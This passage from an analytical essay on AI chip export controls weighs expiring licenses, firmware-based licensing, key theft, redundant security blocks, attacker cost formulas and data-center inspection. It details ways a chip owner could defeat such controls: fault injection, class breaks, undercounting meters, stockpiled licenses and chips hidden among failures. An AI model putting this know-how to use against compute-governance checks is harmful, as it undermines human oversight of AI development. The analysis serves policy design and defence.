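Expiry does not stop an owner from getting genuine licenses by lying. A shell company in Malaysia could pass along nonces from chips that are already in China and send the licenses back. Because the chip in Petrie's main design contains no secret, it can't prove which chip it is. The authorizer controls how many chips run without learning which ones they are or where. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which looks at how governments might use the guarantee processor, likewise notes that refusing renewal disables chips in malicious hands only if someone finds out that they are there.

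An authorizer therefore needs inspections or location verification as well. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposal to combine expiring licenses with location verification by disabling any chip whose location nobody can verify. A smuggler would then need both a false application and a false location, and would need them again at every renewal.

### When the check itself fails

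*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* divides a licensing system into the license, a meter that records how much the chip has been used, and a throttle that stops or slows the chip when the license runs out. Expiry limits the damage from a stolen license, but it depends on the meter and the throttle. An attacker who makes the meter undercount can use a valid license for longer than intended, perhaps forever, and one who gets around the throttle can keep running the chip at full speed after the license runs out.

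Expiring licenses would not have prevented the best-known breaks of consumer DRM. If Microsoft had required a new license every week, Gaasedelen's control of the Xbox One would have let him remove that requirement too. Anyone who uses a boot ROM flaw to control an iPhone's main processor could do the same.

Expiry might still help against a fault that the attacker has to cause again for each license. Suppose a chip has a single license check built into fixed circuitry, and disturbing its power supply can make it accept one invalid license. Assume the Xbox One's success rate of one in 10,000 starts and ten seconds per start. A success then takes 100,000 seconds on average, or about 28 hours, and the chip can't do useful work in the meantime because every restart resets its allowance to zero. If a license lasts one day, the chip works for 24 hours after each 28-hour attack, or less than half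 the time. If it lasts 30 days, the chip works 96 percent of the time.

Short licenses hold up much better than a one-time unlock against an attacker who uses a fault to get a forged license accepted, provided that the chip limits how much use any one license can add. Otherwise a forged license could grant a century of use. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a model for governing AI agents that uses offline licenses, sets such a limit in hardware. But if the fault lets the attacker run his own code, as it did on the Xbox One, he can switch off the license check and needs no further faults until the chip restarts. Petrie's design relies mainly on its thousands of separate blocks to defend against faults.

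The chance of a broken check depends on who builds it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study of how countries could check one another's AI development, describes "severe, unsolved hardware security challenges" for checks on the chip itself. It adds that AI chip designers mostly seem to neglect important practices, such as having leading outside experts attack the design. A purpose-built block should do better than today's chips because it would need fewer than 40,000 transistors and experts could examine it closely. That is somewhat reassuring, but the Xbox One's boot ROM was also very small.

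### Licensing by firmware update

New security blocks would take years to design and manufacture, so Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, proposed a version that a firmware update could add to existing chips. It needs hardware that verifies firmware, prevents a return to older firmware, and has some memory that the owner can't easily alter. Petrie concluded from Nvidia's public documents that its H100 chip has all three features, although he could not tell how much of the protected memory was free.

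In this version, each license names one chip and has a serial number, and the chip accepts it only if the number is higher than any it has used before. A nonce is used only if the chip lacks protected memory. Each license also allows a fixed number of clock cycles, which are ticks of the chip's internal clock. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last almost eight days at 1.5 billion cycles per second.

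Because the authorizer doesn't need to hear from the chip first, it can send several licenses in advance, even by email, and an owner can save them up. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes offline licensing as one of the tools for pausing large training runs worldwide, but a pause would not affect an owner with a stockpile until he had used it up. Petrie suggests that regulators require proof, through attestation, that an owner has used the old licenses before they issue more.

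Protected memory also limits how short licenses can be. Petrie thinks a chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits for recording used licenses. If there are 100 and each license uses up one, each license has to last more than 18 days to cover five years. With 30 bits, each has to last about two months.

Petrie accepts that this version is open to physical attack, but he expects such attacks to need expensive equipment and to be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. The greater danger for a seller of many chips is a flaw in the firmware, which contains the license check and the public key that authenticates licenses. He points out that if the manufacturer signs and releases one version with a security hole, attackers could exploit it indefinitely on any chip whose owner hasn't installed a later version, which is the class break that Rohlf warned about.

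A smuggler also has no reason to install the update. Petrie suggests making installation a condition of the warranty or of easy approval for future purchases, but that affects only customers who buy openly. New chips could leave the factory with the licensing firmware already installed and older versions blocked. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) accepts that much of the world's computing power would stay outside any such system for a long transition period, and argues that covering new chips is enough because the uncovered share will shrink. For export controls, that leaves chips already smuggled unrestricted until they are obsolete.

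In 2024 Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months, a sturdier version six months, and deployment up to a year. He warned that the estimate was rough because details of the chips are not public. Two years later, Ansari still classed hardware off-switches as needing research, meaning they are plausible but have no working prototype. Ansari considers licensing built on the security features of existing chips closer to ready, but not yet strong enough to withstand a state with physical access to the chips.

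### What renewal costs honest owners

An honest owner depends on the authorizer for as long as he uses his chips, and they stop working if he loses contact for long enough. To prevent this, Petrie proposes licenses that last for days, which leaves time to restore contact by satellite or bring in new licenses on a storage device. But a longer license also lets a diverted chip run longer after the authorizer learns of the diversion.

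To see the trade-off, suppose a chip runs constantly and its owner requests the next license when half of the current one is left. If the authorizer discovers the diversion just after granting that license, the chip still has one and a half licenses to use up. The worst outage starts just before the renewal, when the chip has only half a license left.

| License length | Longest outage a chip is sure to survive | Longest a diverted chip keeps running | Share of a four-year life |
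|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 12 hours | 1.5 days | 0.1% |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 10.5 days | 0.7% |
| 30 days | 15 days | 45 days | 3% |
| 180 days | 90 days | 270 days | 18% |

For export controls, a license of a week or a month looks like a reasonable compromise, since a smuggler gains very little and the owner can keep working through most network failures. A government that fears a dangerous training run might want a much shorter license, because the run could finish in 45 days.

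Long licenses do not help after a power cut if a chip's allowance starts at zero when it powers on. A data center that lost its power and its network connection could not restart any chips, even if each had a month of allowance an hour earlier. The firmware version loses the unused part of the current license at power-off but can restart from the next one in storage. Stored licenses therefore let an honest owner recover from an outage, but they are also the stockpile that worries a regulator.

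Renewal also requires data to leave the data center regularly. Petrie puts each chip's nonces at about 10 kilobytes and acknowledges that this may worry operators who deliberately keep their data centers off the internet, since a channel for nonces might also carry secrets. Under the assumptions in his footnote, the authorizer would have to sign two billion licenses a day for a million chips, or about 23,000 every second.

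The penalty for an expired license also matters. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, object that shutting down a whole chip also stops harmless work and creates a single point of failure. They propose slowing AI work by restricting parts of the chip's memory system. In simulations of an older Nvidia chip, the A100, the most effective restrictions cut performance by up to 80 percent. Ansari describes a harsher scheme from RAND, in which a chip with an expired license falls back to 1 percent of its performance. Ten thousand smuggled chips would do the work of 100 under RAND's scheme and the work of 2,000 after an 80 percent cut. A milder penalty does less harm to honest owners during an outage, but it also leaves smugglers with more computing power.

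Nvidia's *No Backdoors No Kill Switches No Spyware* lists MRI machines, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars among the systems that could be at risk because they use its processors. Most of these examples don't apply directly, because CNAS wants these mechanisms mainly on specialized data-center chips. But hospitals and airlines also rent computing from data centers, so an outage at the authorizer could still affect them. Nvidia objects to controls that can disable a chip without the user's knowledge or consent. An operating license can be fully disclosed and needs no "off" signal, but the chip still stops working if the owner's renewal is late.

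### If someone steals or destroys the signing key

Expiry is useless against a thief who has the authorizer's private key. A stolen license works for only a few days, but the key lets him sign a new license for every nonce. The authorizer can't easily change the key, because the matching public key is wired into the chips, and chips already sold will go on accepting the thief's licenses. *Embedded Off-Switches* recommends giving different batches of chips different keys. If a million chips were divided equally among ten keys, stealing one key would expose 100,000 of them.

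In the firmware version, an update could replace the public key, but a thief would not install that update. That version also has a second key worth stealing, the one the manufacturer uses to sign firmware. Petrie notes that instead of stealing a key, an attacker could persuade an employee to build a back door into the firmware.

Losing a key would harm honest owners as much as its theft would harm the authorizer. If someone destroyed every copy, no one could sign another license, and all the chips that depended on the key would stop permanently. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, but each extra copy gives thieves another chance to steal the key.

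Requiring signatures from several parties eases both problems. If any two of three keys are enough to sign a license, a thief has to steal two keys to forge one, and the chips can still get licenses unless two keys are lost. Ansari reports that nobody has built a prototype of this kind of shared control, and that it is unclear what should happen when one of the parties doesn't respond. Any rule that lets the others go ahead without that party also weakens its power to block a license by refusing to sign, so who holds the keys matters as much as how many there are.

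### Consumer and business products that already renew

Office software sold by subscription already uses licenses that expire, and it periodically checks that the customer has paid. Pirates commonly get around this by distributing copies with the check removed, which is the software equivalent of breaking the license checker on a chip.

Makers of business equipment also use licenses. Intel On Demand, which *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* cites as a precedent, requires customers to buy a license before they can use certain processor functions. This shows that a chip maker can tie hardware functions to a license, but not that the license has to expire. Cisco, the network equipment maker, has a fully offline option in which customers copy information by hand between the device and Cisco's website. Honest owners of isolated machines could probably accept a similar process. But companies that buy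 from Intel and Cisco want support and have contracts to honor, so their compliance is weak evidence of how smugglers would behave.

Pay television is the closest consumer parallel to expiring licenses. A satellite broadcaster sends the same scrambled signal to everyone and changes the key that unscrambles it every few seconds. A smart card in the subscriber's receiver works out each new key as long as the subscription is valid. A stolen key stops working within seconds, so pirates copied the cards or used one paid-up card to send each new key to many receivers over the internet.

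Petrie's design blocks that kind of sharing because each license works with only one nonce, so every chip would need its own set of licenses. Pay television has a different advantage, because when pirates break a smart card, the broadcaster can mail every subscriber a new one and stop supporting the old one. The maker of an AI chip can't replace a check built into the silicon, least of all when the chip's owner doesn't want it replaced.

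## Is it harder to unlock ten thousand chips than one?

That depends on how much of the work carries over from one chip to the next. In a class break, nearly all of it does. A per-chip attack has to be repeated on each chip, perhaps with a laser or an ion beam, and some chips won't survive. Many real attacks fall in between. Gaasedelen's attack on the Xbox One was laborious to develop, but repeating it on another console takes only some soldering and patience.

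### What a working chip costs the attacker

A simple formula puts both kinds of attack on one scale:

cost per working chip = (purchase price + research cost ÷ number of chips + work per chip) ÷ share of chips that survive

The attacker pays the research cost once, for engineers, equipment and the chips he ruins while learning. Work per chip covers the labor, machine time and parts he needs for every unit. The number of chips includes those he ruins after the research is done.

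All the figures that follow are assumptions. Let a chip cost $30,000 and the research $50 million, and let the attacker buy 10,000 chips. With a class break that needs no further work and destroys nothing, he pays:

($30,000 + $5,000 + $0) ÷ 1 = $35,000 per working chip

The lock has raised his price by 17 percent, which a buyer who can't get chips legally would probably accept. Now let every chip need $20,000 of work, and let only 80 percent survive:

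($30,000 + $5,000 + $20,000) ÷ 0.8 = $68,750 per working chip

That is more than twice the purchase price. The ruined chips account for $13,750 of it, because the attacker has already spent $55,000 on each chip he destroys. He also ends up with 8,000 working chips instead of 10,000.

The research cost per chip falls as the number of chips unlocked grows. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie designs mainly against a secret, nongovernmental $1 billion project to unlock 10,000 chips or more. If the whole billion goes into research, it adds $100,000 to the cost of each chip when 10,000 are unlocked, but only $1,000 when a million are.

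| Attack | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 1 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class break, $50 million of research | $80,000 | $35,000 | $30,050 |
| Class break, $1 billion of research | $1,030,000 | $130,000 | $31,000 |
| Per-chip attack, $50 million of research | $125,000 | $68,750 | $62,563 |
| Per-chip attack, $1 billion of research | $1,312,500 | $187,500 | $63,750 |

Scale therefore favors the attacker on fixed costs and the defender on per-chip costs. Spread over a million chips, even a billion-dollar research project costs only $1,000 per chip, but no order is large enough to bring the per-chip attack below $62,500. The total cost of the per-chip work also grows from $200 million for 10,000 chips to $20 billion for a million. Time may matter more than money. If each chip takes a machine and its operator one day, 100 machines can process 10,000 chips in 100 days, but a million would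 take 27 years, and the chips would be obsolete long before then.

A million chips is a realistic number. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites analysts' estimates that more than a million Nvidia chips made less powerful for export have reached China through gray markets since October 2022. Those chips presumably went to many buyers, each with far fewer than a million. But if whoever finds a class break sells the method or gives it away, the research cost is spread over all the chips it unlocks, whoever owns them.

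*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* calls physical protection tamper-resistant if it raises the cost of an attack beyond the budgets of some relevant attackers, and tamper-proof only if no relevant attacker has the means to succeed. By that standard, a lock can be tamper-proof against someone with 1,000 smuggled chips but only tamper-resistant against someone who can spread the cost of the same research over a million chips.

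### Rohlf's requirement

Rohlf sets two conditions for a useful mechanism. Defeating it has to be very expensive, and the cost should "at best" grow in proportion to the number of chips. He means at best for the attacker, so opening 10,000 chips should cost at least 10,000 times as much as opening one. His example of failure is a class break through a memory-safety flaw, a programming error that lets an attacker read or overwrite off-limits memory and, in the worst case, run their own code.

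He contrasts this with a chip that gets its key from a physical unclonable function, a circuit that turns tiny accidental manufacturing differences into a number unique to that chip. An attacker who has to extract every key with custom hardware gains experience from the first chip, but can't use its key on the second.

Linear scaling alone isn't enough, however. An attack that needs a $100 part in every chip scales linearly but adds only a third of one percent to the price of a $30,000 chip. Deterrence therefore depends mostly on Rohlf's other condition, that the attack be extremely costly. In the formula, this means the work per chip must be comparable in cost to the chip itself. Unique keys also help only against attacks that require the key, such as forging an attestation, and not against bypassing a license check.

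*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points out that a guarantee processor's firmware and logical design can readily be checked for correctness, while its physical defenses are much harder to verify formally. This helps the defender, because every chip shares any errors in firmware and logic. Those errors are therefore the ones most worth finding before the chips ship. A physical defense may well be imperfect, but the attacker usually has to defeat it again on each chip. A formal proof covers only what its specification describes. If it assumes the circuit works as designed, it does not cover attacks that disturb the power supply, like the one that defeated the Xbox One.

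Practice can also turn a per-chip cost into a fixed one. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a sealed enclosure for the guarantee processor. If someone tried to open it, a detection system would erase the chip's private key and, as an option, blow a large number of microscopic fuses so that the accelerator never works again. This would lower the survival share in the formula. If only half the chips survive, the cost in the per-chip example rises from $68,750 to $110,000.

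But the attacker can practice. Suppose he spoils 500 extra chips while he learns how to open the enclosure safely, and after that loses only 2 percent. The practice chips cost $15 million, or $1,500 for each of his 10,000:

($30,000 + $5,000 + $1,500 + $20,000) ÷ 0.98 ≈ $57,650 per working chip

The enclosure is still expensive to defeat but has lost much of its deterrent effect, and a second group that buys the method can skip the practice. Petrie and his co-authors accept that early versions may have to compromise on security.

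### Ten thousand locks on one chip

*Embedded Off-Switches* takes the opposite approach to a single strong wall, relying on thousands of separate security blocks. A block consists almost entirely of the circuit that verifies signatures. That takes about 9,000 logic gates at roughly four transistors each, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000 transistors, whereas a circuit that produces random numbers can be as small as 70. For 10,000 blocks on Nvidia's H100, which has 80 billion transistors, that gives:

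10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors, or 0.5 percent of the chip

The logic that a block controls can be as simple as a switch that sends a packet of data left if its address starts with 0 and right if it starts with 1. Petrie wants the security transistors placed right beside the working ones, so that trying to cut them out risks destroying the working ones. Someone would also have to audit the finished layout to confirm that every route through the chip passes several blocks. Otherwise an attacker could rewrite their software to use only the unguarded routes.

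In most computer security, the defender has to stop every attack, while the attacker needs only one to succeed. Petrie claims that for locked chips "this heuristic can be reversed", because the attacker has to get past every block without damaging the chip.

The arithmetic behind the claim is impressive. Assume that an attacker can disable one block safely 999 times out of 1,000 and that a single slip ruins the whole chip. The share of chips that survive is then:

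- with 1,000 blocks, 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37 percent
- with 10,000 blocks, 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0045 percent

With the other numbers in the cost formula unchanged, a working chip costs about $150,000 in the first case and $1.2 billion in the second. Even the second figure is too low, because $20,000 would not pay for 10,000 delicate operations. If each operation took an hour and cost $200, they would cost $2 million per chip.

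These results depend heavily on what happens when an attempt fails. If a failure does no harm, the attacker can try again, and 1,000 blocks cost him roughly 1,000 times as much as one, which is far less than $1.2 billion. This is Rohlf's linear scaling applied within a single chip. Fault injection is closer to this case than cutting into the silicon is, because a failed disturbance often leaves the chip intact. Petrie proposes running the blocks' checks at random times, so that one disturbance can't catch them all, and giving each block a detector that cancels its allowance when it detects interference.

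The difficulty also depends on how many blocks the attacker has to beat. Petrie says in his introduction that it is every one, but when he describes the architecture he says that an attacker would need to disable the majority. Chip makers routinely sell large processors with a few defective cores switched off, so a chip doesn't need all its parts to be useful. Suppose that the 10,000 blocks guard 100 separate sections, with 100 blocks each, and that a slip disables only its own section. The share of sections that survive is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90 percent, so an attacker who almost never got a working chip before would now get most of nearly every chip. To prevent this, the designer would have to put many of the blocks in parts that the whole chip depends on, such as its connections to memory.

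How often an attacker makes a mistake will depend on tools that neither side controls. Petrie expects the small size of modern circuits to help defenders, since the most common ion-beam machines can't edit features as fine as those on current accelerators. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* also notes that circuits are shrinking, but adds that some aspects of hardware attacks are getting easier.

### One mistake in ten thousand copies

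Multiplying the odds in this way assumes that the blocks fail independently, but copies of one circuit share its design errors. If the signature check wrongly accepts some malformed licenses, it does so in every block of every chip, and an attacker who discovers the flaw can unlock them all with a class break. Redundancy increases the work per chip and reduces the share of chips that survive the attack, but it does not change the class-break rows of the cost table.

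The remaining protection depends on how hard the shared error is to find. Suppose each $50 million research effort has a one-in-ten chance of finding one. An attacker would then spend $500 million on average to find one, which adds $50,000 per chip to the cost of unlocking 10,000 chips but only $500 per chip for a million. So Petrie's reversal holds for attacks on the finished silicon, but the usual rule that an attacker needs to win only once still applies to the design.

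Petrie anticipates the problem and proposes mixing several kinds of block on the same chip. Some would differ in physical layout and others in signature method, including some methods meant to withstand quantum computers. Another kind would use a secret key shared with the authorizer instead of a public key. If no single design covers all the essential logic, an attacker needs a separate flaw for each. If there are three independent designs and the attacker has a one-in-ten chance of breaking each, the chance of breaking all three is one in a thousand.

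One variant uses no cryptography. The factory stores 10,000 random bits in each block and gives the authorizer a copy. Each request lists 50 of those bits, and a valid license must contain their values. Petrie assumes about 100 licenses over five years, which would reveal at most 5,000 bits, or half the secret. He estimates that an attacker who had recorded every license would then need 2²⁵ guesses to forge another, or about a year at one guess per second.

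That estimate is too high if the block asks for a new set of bits after each wrong guess. The attacker already knows any given bit half the time, and when he doesn't, he guesses it correctly half the time. He is therefore right about each bit three times out of four:

0.75⁵⁰ ≈ 5.7 × 10⁻⁷, or one success in about 1.8 million guesses

At one guess per second, the attack takes about 20 days. The weakness matters only late in the chip's life. After one year, when an eavesdropper would know about a tenth of the bits, the same attack would take around 300,000 years. Storing 20,000 bits instead of 10,000 would raise the 20 days to roughly 500 years. This fix is easy to make at the design stage, but if a factory had already made the chips, every block of this type would have had the same weakness, and no update could have repaired it.

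Mixed designs could still share a weakness, because the same company would probably lay out all the blocks and test them with the same tools. A factory might want a test mode that switches every block off to check new chips. If the company built one in and failed to disable it before shipping, an attacker could defeat all the designs at once. Ansari sees a related danger in a backdoor deliberately inserted during design or manufacture, because it would spread through a whole production run, while editing thousands of chips individually would be "economically implausible" even for a state. As a countermeasure, Petrie proposes taking apart and photographing a random sample of finished chips.

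Ansari also thinks that a budget of 40,000 transistors per block is tight once each block includes detectors for interference and defenses against side-channel attacks, which deduce secrets from a circuit's power use or radiation. The side-channel concern doesn't apply to Petrie's main design, whose blocks contain only a public key and so have no secret to leak. It does apply to the variants with stored secrets, and every variant needs the detectors. Even so, the budget could grow. If each block needed five times as many transistors, 10,000 blocks would take up 2.5 percent of an H100, or a designer could keep to 0.5 percent with 2,000 blocks. Ansari's other concern, that blocks spread over the whole chip have no single protective boundary around them, is harder to answer.

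No prototype exists yet, so nobody has measured how often an attacker's tools would slip, how many blocks the attacker could leave locked, or whether the different designs would fail independently. Petrie also notes that thousands of extra blocks could complicate the chip's layout, that the leading chip designers would have to cooperate, and that a flaw in the blocks could stop honest customers' chips. The redundancy meant to stop attackers adds to this last risk. If one failed block disables a chip, and each block is assumed to have a one-in-a-million chance of failing by itself during the chip's life, about 1 percent of legitimate chips with 10,000 blocks would fail this way.

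### Chips that work, but not well enough

If unlocking chips leaves them fragile, the attacker will keep losing computing time to failures. A large training run usually keeps all its chips in step, so when one fails, the others stop until the run restarts from its last saved state. At one failure per thousand chips a day, an unlocked cluster of 10,000 chips would have ten failures a day.

Healthy clusters come surprisingly close to that. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) summarizes Meta's training of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 chips, which 419 unexpected interruptions halted over 54 days, and attributes 78 percent of them to hardware. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report a lower rate from a later Meta job on about 32,000 chips, but also a failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 chips. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026)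 cites a separate estimate of one every 30 minutes at that size. *ReviveMoE* (2026) relays IBM's figure of 2 to 5 percent of hardware failing each month. Converted to a common scale, the rates look like this:

| Cluster | Reported figure | Failures per 1,000 chips a day |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, 16,384 chips | 419 interruptions in 54 days | 0.5 |
| Meta, about 32,000 chips | 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day | 0.3, assuming eight chips per server |
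| Meta, 100,000 chips | One failure every 18 minutes | 0.8 |
| Estimate for 100,000 chips | One failure about every 30 minutes | 0.5 |
| IBM | 2 to 5 percent of hardware a month | 0.7 to 1.7, assuming the figure applies to chips |

The assumed rate of one failure per thousand chips per day is therefore about twice what Meta saw with Llama 3, and within IBM's range. Failures at that rate wouldn't stop a training run. Salpekar and colleagues measured restarts of up to ten minutes at around 100,000 chips, and a smaller cluster should restart faster. Even at ten minutes each, ten failures a day would take up 100 minutes, or 7 percent of the day.

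Tampering would have to make the chips far less reliable to seriously disrupt training. If ten chips in every thousand failed each day, the cluster would stall 100 times a day for ten minutes each, losing 1,000 of its 1,440 minutes, or 69 percent. Better software can recover much of that time. Salpekar and colleagues divide the cluster into groups that each train on a share of the data. When a chip fails, only its own group restarts while the others carry on. This reduced the stall from ten minutes to three and raised useful training time at the scale they studied from 44 to 80 percent. An attacker could use the same published method, and with three-minute stalls he would lose 21 percent of the day to 100 failures.

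ByteDance's results also suggest that software can compensate for a lot of unreliable hardware. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter*, the company kept a training job on 9,600 chips doing useful work 97 percent of the time for three months while detecting more than 38,000 explicit failures. That would be about 90 times Meta's per-chip failure rate for Llama 3, so the two companies probably count failures differently.

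The published rates mostly count interruptions rather than dead chips, though, and many interruptions end with a restart. If tampering permanently disabled ten chips per thousand each day, an attacker with 10,000 chips would lose 100 a day and have to replace the equivalent of the whole cluster in 100 days. IBM also found that many hardware failures needed repair by the vendor, which the owner of smuggled chips could hardly request.

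Chips that fail without stopping could be worse. Some slow down, and *MCCL* (2026) calls such faults harder to deal with than outright breakdowns because a slow component can hold up a run for thousands of steps. Others produce wrong numbers without warning, which engineers call silent data corruption. This happens even in hardware that no one has tampered with. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports that Meta blamed it for six interruptions during the 54 days of Llama 3 training, and that Google estimated one event every week or two while training its Gemini models.

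Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors and silent corruption to seven machines, and some of the investigations took days. In one case, the corruption affected 32 consecutive numbers out of the model's two trillion. If chip surgery left one chip in 100 subtly faulty, a cluster of 10,000 would contain 100 of them. Such faults are probably the defender's best hope from imperfect tampering, but Meta's engineers also built a program to find them by repeating the same training steps on each machine and comparing the results. An attacker could screen chips that way before using them, though this would require more work per chip and lower the share that pass.

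### Slower chips, spares and smaller jobs

An attacker can use unlocked chips that are less reliable or slower than new ones. He can keep spares ready, as Salpekar and colleagues did to avoid spending minutes finding replacements. At the $68,750 per working chip in the per-chip example, keeping 5 percent spares for a 10,000-chip cluster, or 500 chips, would cost about $34 million. He can also accept slower chips, as long as they all run at a similar speed so that none holds up the rest. At 70 percent of full speed, the cost rises to about $98,000 for each full chip's worth of computing.

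Or he can avoid large training runs and use the chips to run finished models (inference). Ten thousand chips split into 1,250 groups of eight could each run their own copy of a model. A failed chip would then interrupt one group, or 0.08 percent of the cluster, while the other 1,249 kept answering requests. Very large models need bigger groups, and *ReviveMoE* presents a way to speed up recovery in such systems, but a failure still does far less damage than when 10,000 chips have to work in step. Fragility therefore protects best against someone training a leading model and does little to stop someone serving an existing one to many users.

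The defender can also slow an unlicensed chip instead of stopping it, as Ma and Forzani propose with their limits on the chip's memory system. They simulated only inference, and each limit mainly slowed one part of it. Cutting a shared memory store, the cache, to an eighth of its capacity slowed the reading of a prompt by 80 percent but the writing of an answer by just 3 percent. Making the cache eight times slower to respond had the opposite effect. A chip would need both limits, because an owner facing only one could use the chip for the task that limit barely slowed. Ma and Forzani also assume that nobody can alter the hardware, which a per-chip attacker would try to do.

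If a lock only slows chips down, an attacker can buy more of them instead of unlocking any, which limits what he will pay for an attack. At half speed, two locked chips match one unlocked chip and cost $60,000, not counting power and space. The per-chip attack costs $68,750, so he would buy the extra chips. At one fifth of full speed, he would need five chips for $150,000, so the attack is cheaper. At the 1 percent in RAND's licensing scheme, he would need $3 million of locked chips. A class break at $35,000 per chip is cheaper than buying extra chips in all three cases.

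## Does keeping chips in data centers help when the owner is the attacker?

Keeping AI chips in data centers could help because a regulator could count them and look inside the servers. A company that tampered with thousands of chips might then have to explain what happened to them. Hobbyists who hacked consoles at home didn't face this risk of discovery. How much it deters a chip owner depends on whether he has to let inspectors in and what he would lose if they found tampering.

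### What a regulator can count

High-end data-center AI chips made up less than 0.00025 percent of all chips produced in 2023, or fewer than one in 400,000, according to an estimate cited in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. If factories make about a trillion chips a year, an assumed round figure, that is at most 2.5 million AI chips. Output has grown since then, but a rule for these chips would still not affect the chips in phones, cars and washing machines.

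The chips are also concentrated. According to the same paper, companies at the frontier of AI typically use more than 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If each chip uses one kilowatt, including cooling, a cluster of that size draws 100 megawatts, about as much as a small city. Ansari points out that electricity records and infrared images can reveal large computing sites. But power use alone doesn't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and nobody has published the method's false alarm rate.

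A registry would help with the rest by giving every chip a unique identifier and tracking it from the factory to the data center and finally to its destruction, much as inspectors account for nuclear material. Fewer than two dozen factories could make advanced chips in 2023, so tracking would have to start in only a few places. Ansari considers such a registry achievable in the near term and physical inspection already possible, though inspection takes a lot of labor and can't provide continuous monitoring.

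No console maker had anything like this. Microsoft sold the Xbox One through shops to millions of households and had no right to enter their homes. It could block a tampered console from its online service but had no way to find one whose owner stayed offline.

The proponents' case weakens if AI developers stop needing large buildings. Ansari cites startups that have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on machines spread over several continents, using ordinary internet connections. It is unclear whether these methods can scale to the largest models. If they can, an owner could split his chips among many small sites that each draw little power, and inspectors would have to visit them all.

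### What the owner can do behind the same doors

The owner controls a data center's guards, cameras and access logs. Skeptics can therefore argue that the security proponents rely on would also keep outsiders from seeing the owner tamper with the chips. A company also has more resources than a hacker working at home, including engineers, a budget, and racks of identical chips to practice on. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* adds that chip security has mostly protected users from other people, whereas here "the users themselves could be attackers."

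Such an owner can also take his time at little expense. If we assume that a $30,000 chip loses its value evenly over four years, each day it sits in a workshop costs him about $20, and 100 chips kept there for a month cost him about $62,000.

An owner could hide altered or diverted chips among ordinary breakdowns. IBM has reported that 2 to 5 percent of hardware fails each month. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 chips would have 200 to 500 units out of service in any month. The owner could send altered chips to the repair shop along with the broken ones, or report working chips as scrap and ship them elsewhere. A registry can prevent this only if someone witnesses the destruction of the chips it lists as destroyed.

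### When an inspector matters

Whether the regulator or the owner gains more from the data center depends on the kind of owner. CNAS distinguishes three settings by how much an attacker will spend and how much he fears discovery. In a minimally adversarial setting he spends little and very much wants to avoid discovery. In a covertly adversarial setting he will spend heavily but still doesn't want anyone to catch him. In an openly adversarial setting he will spend very heavily and doesn't care who finds out. With illustrative owners filled in, the settings compare as follows:

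| Setting | Possible owner | What inspection adds | What the chip needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally adversarial | A cloud company in an allied country | Reassurance from an occasional visit | Ordinary commercial security |
| Covertly adversarial | A firm that wants to keep buying chips legally | Deterrence, if tampering leaves marks | Tamper evidence |
| Openly adversarial | A smuggler's customer, or a government that refuses entry | Nothing | Protection that works without any visits |

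An electricity meter shows why tamper evidence can be enough in the covert case. The meter is in the customer's house, so he can open it whenever he likes. The utility puts a numbered seal on it, and the next inspector can see if the seal has been broken. This deters the customer because he wants to stay connected and avoid a fine. A good seal on a chip would deter a company that depends on future deliveries in the same way.

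A tamper-evident seal is useless if nobody will ever inspect it. Someone who buys smuggled chips works hard to hide where they are, but once they are hidden he has no reason to hide the tampering, so he belongs in the openly adversarial setting despite his secrecy.

An owner can also accept inspections and later end them. North Korea expelled the inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in December 2002 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. A government that had collected 100,000 sealed chips under an inspection agreement could also expel its inspectors, and the seals would then be worthless. Ansari thinks tamper evidence on the IAEA's model is the right standard for governed chips, but notes that the agency works only with the consent of its member states and can't switch off a nuclear plant remotely. Ansari also notes that detectors at a border can pick up radiation from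 nuclear material, while AI chips give off no such signal.

Where inspectors can't go, the chip needs its own physical protection, such as a sealed enclosure that erases the chip's keys when someone opens it. Some commercial devices for guarding cryptographic keys already work this way. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* notes that an AI chip draws hundreds of watts, so its enclosure has to let heat out without giving an attacker a way in. The enclosure would also keep out the owner's repair staff, and a false alarm could destroy an honest customer's chip. If one enclosure in a thousand destroyed its chip this way each year, a cluster of 100,000 chips would lose 100 a year.

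### What 300 checks can find

Inspectors couldn't open every chip in a large data center, but they could pick some at random. The chance that they find at least one altered chip is:

1 − (1 − share of chips altered × chance of spotting an altered chip)ⁿ, where n is the number of chips checked

Suppose the owner has altered 1 percent of the chips and inspectors check 300 at random. If a check always reveals tampering, the chance of finding at least one altered chip is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. If each check detects tampering only half the time, the chance falls to 1 − 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 78 percent, and the inspectors would need about 600 checks to get back to 95 percent.

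The size of the site hardly matters. Three hundred random checks work about as well on a million chips as on 10,000, so large fleets favor the inspector against an owner who alters a fixed share of them. They favor an owner who needs only a few altered chips, because those make up a smaller share of a larger fleet. For 300 checks, the formula gives:

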